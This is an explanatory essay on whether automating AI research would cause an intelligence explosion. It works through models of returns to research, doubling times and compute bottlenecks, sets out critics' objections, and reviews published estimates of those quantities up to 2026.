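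Eth and Davidson begin their argument when AI systems can do every part of AI research that people do. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained such a system can use the same chips to run many copies. They estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of an early 2025 system this way, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy could do the work of a top researcher, the company would have far more researchers than the whole field has now. They acknowledged that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until their software became more efficient.

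From studies of language models, Eth and Davidson estimated that software improvements by human researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every six months. They guessed that automated researchers would cut the halving time to a month or two. Each improvement would then let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner unless it was too much harder to find.

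A toy example in their paper shows how close the two outcomes can be. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4½ months, and progress fizzles out. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the second takes three. The doublings then take 2 months, 1½ months and just over 1 month, and any number of them would take less than eight months in total. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

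### The arithmetic of the feedback

The returns to research, *r*, turn this dividing line into a number. Let *A* be software efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers of a fixed ability the chips can run. Let *C* be all the research effort that anyone has ever put into the software. If we choose units so that both start at 1,

A = C^r.

When *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency, but when *r* is ½, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

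To double *A*, the researchers have to multiply *C* by 2^(1/r), since raising that factor to the power *r* gives 2. The new effort they need for each doubling therefore also grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). (If *C* rises from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 9, the first doubling takes 2 units of work and the next takes 6.) Meanwhile the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*, so at every stage of a doubling there are twice as many of them as at the same stage of the one before. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in workers gives

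length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This is less than 1 whenever *r* is greater than 1. The table applies it to ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, with the first taking six months.

| Returns to research (r) | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
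|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 23 days | 26 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 7 years | 27 years |

At *r* = 1.5, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth all fit into another three months. But the process starts in much the same way whatever *r* is. The first three doublings take about 15 months at *r* = 1.5, 18 months at *r* = 1 and 25 months at *r* = 0.7, so an observer might not know for a year or more whether an explosion had begun.

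All these times scale with the length of the first doubling. If there are enough automated researchers to complete it in one month, a thousandfold gain takes a little over four months at *r* = 1.5 and about four and a half years at *r* = 0.7. Eth and Davidson note that even at *r* = 0.7, where progress fizzles, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider comparable to the present pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

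In Solomonoff's model, each halving of computing costs took the same amount of work as the last. The formula matches this only in the limit as *r* grows without bound, where 2^(1/r − 1) approaches ½ and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson's argument holds under much weaker conditions, since improvements can become harder to find as long as *r* stays above 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates research, because human research leaves a record of effort and results. Epoch AI explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that if algorithms have improved faster than the effort behind them has grown, the conventional model predicts an explosion once AI supplies the effort. Eth and Davidson judged from that record that *r* is probably above 1.

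### Crowded research and a ceiling

The simple formula treats ten researchers working for a month as equal to one researcher working for ten months. But they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same result. Davidson and Houlden (2025) allowed for this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by changing the ratio between successive doubling times to 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where *p* falls below 1 as extra researchers become less useful. If *p* is ½, for example, ten doublings take about 38 months at *r* = 1.5 and about 11 years at *r* = 0.7. Crowding slows an explosion and makes a fizzle less severe, but the dividing line remains at *r* = 1. Solomonoff had thought that machines might instead gain from working together, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can.

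Davidson and Houlden also assumed a limit on software efficiency. They guessed that it lies between a million and ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, and they made *r* fall by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. With their median starting value of 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is a million times the starting efficiency, or 20 doublings away, progress starts to slow after three or four doublings.

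They assigned a probability of about 60% to a software explosion that fits more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% to one that fits in more than ten. This forecast is more moderate than that of Bostrom, who thought it plausible that machines could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Much of their forecast rests on guesswork, especially about the ceiling, and they wrote that they put little faith in the exact figures.

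### Other feedback loops

Leaving out hardware simplifies the argument but makes an explosion look less likely than it would be if AI systems could also improve chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone could sustain acceleration. The figure is about 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and about 80% for the production of more chips. These are subjective estimates, and an acceleration that depends on building factories would presumably take much longer to start.

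Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined such effects in one economic model. Research in one industry can make research in another more productive, and higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years. The result requires AI that can do all software research, which is a demanding condition, but it shows that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal.

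Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the general condition using elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that a 1% rise in software efficiency directly raises the output of new improvements by 0.4%, because researchers have better tools and ideas to build on. It also makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of added capability raises the output of improvements by 0.9%. The gain in capability therefore adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72%, for a total of 1.12%. Because the total exceeds 1%, progress accelerates without more people or chips. If the systems could help with only part of the research, so that the 0.9 fell to 0.5, the total would be 0.8% and progress would slow.

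Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". Even when machines do all the research, an explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find too quickly or some other input runs short. That input could be compute, data or human judgement that AI systems cannot replace.

### More researchers or better ones

Another limitation of the simple model is that its AI researchers become more numerous but never cleverer. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson tried to include ability by counting an improvement as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of researchers would. This keeps the arithmetic the same, but it assumes that ability and numbers are interchangeable.

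*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) challenges that assumption. The standard model implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT language model. The paper instead treats research as a collection of tasks. More capable AI systems can do more kinds of task, while more efficient ones supply more labour from the same chips for tasks they can already do. The difference matters if the remaining tasks are difficult, because a million more copies would not help with a task that none of them could do.

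Ord thinks the omission makes the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could choose to work on ability whenever that looked more productive than working on efficiency. This is a good point if the model is otherwise correct. But if the systems cannot yet do some essential part of the research, the model's assumption that they replace people entirely is already too strong.

### The length of a generation

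In the formula for *r*, improvement is continuous, so every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In reality, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any work. Ord calls the time for one complete round the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive the process can be.

Suppose that each round takes a month and that each new system has the square of the last one's ability. Ability rises very quickly, from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, but after a year there have been only 12 rounds and it is still finite. Now suppose that each round adds only one unit of ability but takes half as long as the round before. If the first takes a month, infinitely many rounds fit into two months, and ability grows without limit in that time. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length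 to be finite, however large the gains are. The gains must also not shrink so fast that their total is finite.

In the worked example, at *r* = 1.5, the thirtieth doubling takes about five hours. If a new system still took a month to train, each generation would have to improve on the last by more than a hundred doublings to keep up that pace. Eth and Davidson partly anticipated this objection, noting that AI researchers could use some of their gains to make training faster, which would shorten the generations. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten them indefinitely. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but it takes months to design a better training run and decades to develop a new method of printing chips. The quick changes alone would probably stop yielding improvements.

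Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a time, but not to head for infinity. Progress would begin at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI systems took over more of the work and generations became shorter, the growth rate would climb. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off near some ceiling.

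Physical limits put some ceiling on progress. Eth and Davidson note that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. Signals also take time to travel through the hardware, and even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. Ord warns that progress could stop well short of these limits if neural networks turn out to be a poor design compared with something nobody has thought of, or if there is too little data to train some skills.

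## The case that improvement would be slow or would stall

Most people who doubt an intelligence explosion accept that machines will help design better machines. But they doubt that the gains would stay large long enough to make machines far more intelligent than us, or they think that something other than design skill would soon limit how fast machines improve.

### How long fast growth would have to last

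The philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. Advocates of an explosion usually imagine a machine at least a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most advocates assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

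Thorstad thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that a steep trend is not enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed. The model failed because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, which broke the feedback the model relied on. An AI feedback loop could break too, and Thorstad suggests several places where it might.

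Thorstad argues that improvement would slow partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation), but by the 2000s they won approval for fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it.

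He is right about that, but the formula for *r* already allows for it. Even at *r* = 1.5, where progress explodes, each doubling takes 59% more work than the last. The fact that ideas get harder to find is an objection only if the work grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers. The example of chips favours an explosion. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, or a gain of about two million times. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers rose with the capacity of the chips, there would have been two million times as many of them to do eighteen times the work. Drug research looks much less favourable, since its productivity fell more than fortyfold without a comparable gain.

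Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more damaging. To get infinite intelligence in 18 months, Bostrom assumed that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supported this with Moore's law, which he supposed was the product of a roughly constant research effort. In fact the effort had risen enormously, which suggests that chips became harder to improve. Thorstad also finds Chalmers's example of Turing unconvincing, because Turing worked when the easy ideas were still available, and many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These criticisms undermine two famous arguments for the explosion, but not Eth and Davidson's, which appeared a year later and accounts for the rising effort.

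Another objection is that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. However, whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises linearly. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much more research a better machine could do, which is what the feedback loop depends on.

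Thorstad also points to limits on hardware. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces dangerous heat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits are a good reason to doubt that chips will improve explosively, but a weaker reason to doubt an explosion in software alone.

He concedes that falling research productivity may not severely hinder progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. His case is therefore strong against the prediction that machines will soon be thousands of times as intelligent as people, but much weaker against the outcome Davidson and Houlden think probable, in which several years of ordinary progress happen in one.

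### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of all the others. He debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single AI, perhaps built by a small team, might improve itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world.

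Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to make tools for making better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was decades ahead of its time, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as crucial ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders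 and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea.

Yudkowsky replied, as he usually did, that Engelbart's team, unlike an AI, could not improve its own brains. Hanson did not think a better-designed mind would be enough. He thought a mind's architecture, meaning its few most important features, mattered less than its content, the many particular things it knows and can do. If someone built a better-planned city in the desert, he said, few people would leave New York for it, because a city's value comes from the people there and the specific things they do. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it a millionfold, but he thought taking over the world would require far more.

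Yudkowsky thought a few insights could bring a lot of progress. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, and he said at least 90% of it is junk, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very long. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence.

Later events partly support both sides. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He preferred projects like Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. The makers of large language models instead got remarkable results from a general learning method and vast amounts of text. This resembles Open Philanthropy's (2016) suggestion, in response to Hanson, that a few learning algorithms might produce a system as complicated as he thought necessary. But Hanson had also said that an AI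 would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and the text supplied that knowledge. The next machines have no comparable body of text by more intelligent beings to learn from.

If further progress needs thousands of small insights, a small team would struggle to produce them, but a large number of machines might not. A company that could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in its own data centres would have the large community that Hanson describes.

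Hanson expected fast progress overall. He argued that the world economy had abruptly started to grow a hundred or more times faster on three occasions, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. From this pattern he expected a fourth change, perhaps within a century, after which the economy would double every week to every month. He thought that many firms, sharing standards and buying from one another, would produce this growth together. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that it is unclear why the trend should continue, since we would predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York from what we know about explosions, not from past growth rates. The objection is reasonable, but Hanson was at least reasoning from real events, whereas Yudkowsky was reasoning about a kind of machine that nobody had seen.

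Hanson also distrusted the mathematics of explosions. He wrote that if you model only two things that speed each other up, you can easily get growth to infinity. In a real economy, dozens of factors affect one another, and the total usually grows exponentially.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not increase a factory's output. He thought that people solve problems mostly with tools and knowledge that civilisation has built up, and that civilisation, not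 any single mind, will produce superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky quoted Chollet's essay at length and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The weakest part of Chollet's case is his use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet took this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see anyone draw conclusions about AI from it. Yudkowsky explained that, among all possible sequences of coin tosses, a thousand heads in a row are followed by tails as often as by another head. But real problems have patterns, so someone who has just seen a thousand heads would do well to bet on another, and a mind that is good at finding patterns will do well at a great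 many problems.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its great problems. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are little evidence of what a different design could do. The failure of even the cleverest chimpanzee to build a rocket does not show that no human could. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days from the rules alone and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

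This last example shows that a machine does not always need our accumulated culture, but Go is an unusually favourable case. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so the program could play against itself as often as necessary. A machine testing whether a drug was safe would have to wait for patients to take it. Forethought partly answers this by arguing that AI researchers could work entirely within a data centre to develop a learning method that needs less experience, and that the method would very likely work on real tasks too. That would reduce the number of trials a machine needed, though not how long each one took.

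Chollet's remaining argument is historical. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet he thought that physics had advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. He concluded that self-improving systems make linear progress in practice, because as one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, which required people to get round its bottlenecks. He broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy. A better reply is that human science lacks the feedback that the argument for an explosion relies on. A discovery in physics does not create more physicists, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train one, whereas more efficient AI software would almost immediately allow more AIs to do research.

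### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the delay comes at a later stage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but slowly. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing applications and adopting them. In Narayanan's example of programming, researchers invent language models, companies use them to build code editors, and some individuals start making simple apps. Highly personalised software for everyone might come only later.

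AI methods, products and adoption advance at different speeds. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulations change slowly. They also give little weight to AI's exam results, which show that methods are improving but are poor evidence that products are useful.

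All this could be true and an intelligence explosion could still happen. An AI company does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt its system before using it to design the next one. Slow adoption would matter more if the company needed income from customers to buy chips, or needed other industries to build factories and power stations for it. The argument therefore applies more strongly to an explosion that depends on hardware than to one in software alone. *AI is not normal technology* also reasonably objects that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

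### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) explains why very good machines might have modest effects by comparing production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth would accelerate only once machines could do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back.

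Suppose a job consists of twenty one-hour tasks, done one after another. If machines do ten of them instantly, the job takes half as long. If they do seventeen, people still need three hours, so output per hour rises less than sevenfold. If they do nineteen, it rises twentyfold, and only automating the last task removes the limit. Most of the gain comes at the end, so progress might seem disappointing for years and then become very fast.

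In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to the American economy. They find that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Economies have therefore gained mainly by moving work from people to machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that AI would raise output by only 4% by 2040, and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

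Those estimates depend heavily on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where AI brings improvement at the pace of Moore's law everywhere, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls even this too slow and predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come earlier. Both sides think weak links would eventually disappear, and they disagree mostly about when.

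Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers, because strengthening a chain requires strengthening every link, while breaking any one link is enough to break it. A machine that was superhuman only at software could still help someone attack a bank or a virology laboratory.

AI research involves far fewer tasks than the whole economy, and a company that wanted to automate its research could concentrate on those tasks. Eth and Davidson's argument begins once machines can do all of them. But the machines would still need computers to run their experiments on.

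### The compute bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts limited computing power among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. AI researchers learn what works largely by training and testing systems, which takes a great deal of computing power. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

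How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its labour per chip when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to chips. When σ is 0, neither input can replace the other. Jones and Tonetti use "weak links" to mean an elasticity below 1.

A standard formula shows the consequences. Let *K* be computing power, *L* research labour and *S* the speed of research, all equal to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weights and the elasticity is constant, then

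S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

S = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L).

This is like research in which every result takes an hour of thinking and then an hour of computing. With unlimited researchers the thinking takes no time, but the computing still takes an hour, so research can at most double in speed. In the formula, *K* stays at 1 and 1/*L* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 2 ÷ 1 = 2.

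The same thing happens at any elasticity below 1. Because ρ is negative, the term *L*^ρ disappears as *L* grows, and research speed approaches a ceiling of

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.8 the exponent is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the ceiling is 2⁴ = 16 times the present speed. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the present speed.

| Research labour, compared with today | Research speed at σ = 0.5 | Research speed at σ = 0.8 | Research speed at σ = 1 |
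|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 8.3 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 14 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | Unlimited |

When σ is 1, the formula becomes S = √(KL). Research still needs some computing power, but more labour can always make up for a shortage, so there is no ceiling. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the labour term keeps growing, so the company could eventually do without most of its experiments.

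Any ceiling on research speed prevents an endless explosion, because each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the last, and research at its top speed can't accelerate to compensate. But a high ceiling would still allow large gains first. Suppose that *r* is 1.5, that the next doubling would take six months at today's speed, and that there are enough AI researchers to reach the ceiling immediately. If the ceiling is 16 times today's speed, the first doubling takes 11 days, and six doublings, a 64-fold gain, take less than ten months. The seventh takes six months, and later ones take longer still. If the ceiling is twice today's speed, the first doubling takes three months and the third takes seven and a half.

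Removing the ceiling does not guarantee an explosion either. At σ = 1, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 41%, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2 rather than 1. Giving computing power more weight raises this threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives it a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to research to a third. If σ is above 1, research speed eventually rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and the threshold returns to *r* = 1.

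The assumption of equal weights is also questionable. It implies that a 1% increase in chips would help research today exactly as much as a 1% increase in labour. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a world with all our chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks a tenth as fast as an ordinary employee. If Bob used the formula with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, he would conclude that no number of brilliant colleagues could more than double his speed. He would obviously be wrong, because labour is so scarce in his world. It may be scarce in ours too, since companies have added computing power much faster than staff. Giving computing power a weight of a quarter raises the ceilings from 2 and 16 to 4 and 256, while a weight of three-quarters lowers them to 1.3 and 3.2.

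A more fundamental reply is that cleverer researchers would need fewer or smaller experiments. They could choose the most informative ones, abandon failures early and learn more from each result. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast but had ordinary access to computers. He guessed that they might progress 50 times as fast, because they would pick experiments that finished sooner and used less computing power. He thought today's researchers would progress at most five times as fast if their computers were a thousand times as fast. Both figures are guesses, but the first is more optimistic than even the last column of the table.

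Better software would also help because, as Forethought points out, it would produce the same abilities with less computing and data. If training efficiency doubled, the same chips could run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. In the formula, *K* would then rise along with *L* without any new chips, and research speed would have no fixed ceiling at any elasticity.

But this works only if experiments on systems of a given ability remain useful. Some methods that succeed in small systems fail in large ones. If researchers have to test their ideas on the largest system they can train, each important test will use most of the available chips, however efficient the software becomes. AI researchers' ability to get round the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

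## What has been measured about AI improving AI

Much of the argument so far depends on the returns to research, *r*, and the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, σ. Economists and AI researchers have estimated both from records of past research. In 2026 AI companies also published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outsiders tested whether AI systems could do research by themselves.

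### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. If efficiency and effort both double every year, *r* is 1. Researchers usually measure efficiency growth by how much less computing power a program needs each year to get the same score on a fixed test.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the history of computer chess to make an early estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares that estimate with later ones.

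| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

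Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 and no central value. Most of the ranges in the table include 1 and so are compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle. The exception is the estimate for language models, the most relevant case. But if σ is 1, the heavy weight that the same article gives to computing power reduces the figure of 1.89 to 0.63.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the newest estimate, 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate assumes that each year software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The staff figure is fairly secure, but the efficiency figure is an average of four estimates that differ widely.

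The most direct of the four estimates comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the fall in price implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would make *r* about 1.36. Two more estimates, from the training of language models and of image classifiers, are a little lower. For the last, Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the system. The remaining changes improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, or about 9% a year. On that figure *r* is about 0.1, which rules out an explosion from software alone.

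It is unclear which figure to use, because an explosion from software alone would have to happen with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power available for training, and suppose that a system's ability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 10, better algorithms help until *A* reaches 10 and ability reaches 100. After that, no algorithm helps without more chips. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that depend on more computing power because companies were adding chips so quickly. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods, but nobody knows how many exist.

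*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for its inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. According to the paper, this figure should not be read as a probability. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

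The paper's other condition, that AI must learn to do new kinds of research task quickly enough, held in 85% of the combinations. This result relies on tests by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, and that length has doubled about every four months since 2023. The paper estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This estimate assumes that a task is hard only because it is long. If choosing a good question is hard for some other reason, the condition is less secure than 85% suggests. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot show whether there is a compute bottleneck.

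### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback from AI improving AI while people still do part of the work. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many AI tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this scale.

1. Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips. This makes the returns to research about 1.
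2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. When *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research effort as the last. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must therefore double the research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

They then estimated how much each point had actually raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that had no clear effect on their productivity. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

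So in September 2026 the feedback seemed too weak to sustain itself. Even 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and in a 2025 trial experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Research also needs more than engineers' labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so later models might already give larger gains.

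The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of the yearly growth in training efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. If inputs triple each year, the lowest estimate gives an *r* of 0.37 and a threshold of about 42% per point. The highest gives an *r* of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

### How far labour can replace computing power

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the first estimate for leading AI companies of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If it can easily replace them, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher.

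Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at 2.58. That is well above 1, so there would be no compute bottleneck. They then repeated the calculation on the assumption that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages as models grew, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

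Data from the same companies in the same years therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10%. The two reports may define research differently, but the second puts the ratio of research to training 27 times higher. A constant ratio also implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

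The higher estimate is fragile too. Calculating the price of computing power another way lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. With equal weights for labour and computing power, a σ of 0.89 would still let research go nearly 300 times as fast as today, so computing power would hardly be a bottleneck in practice.

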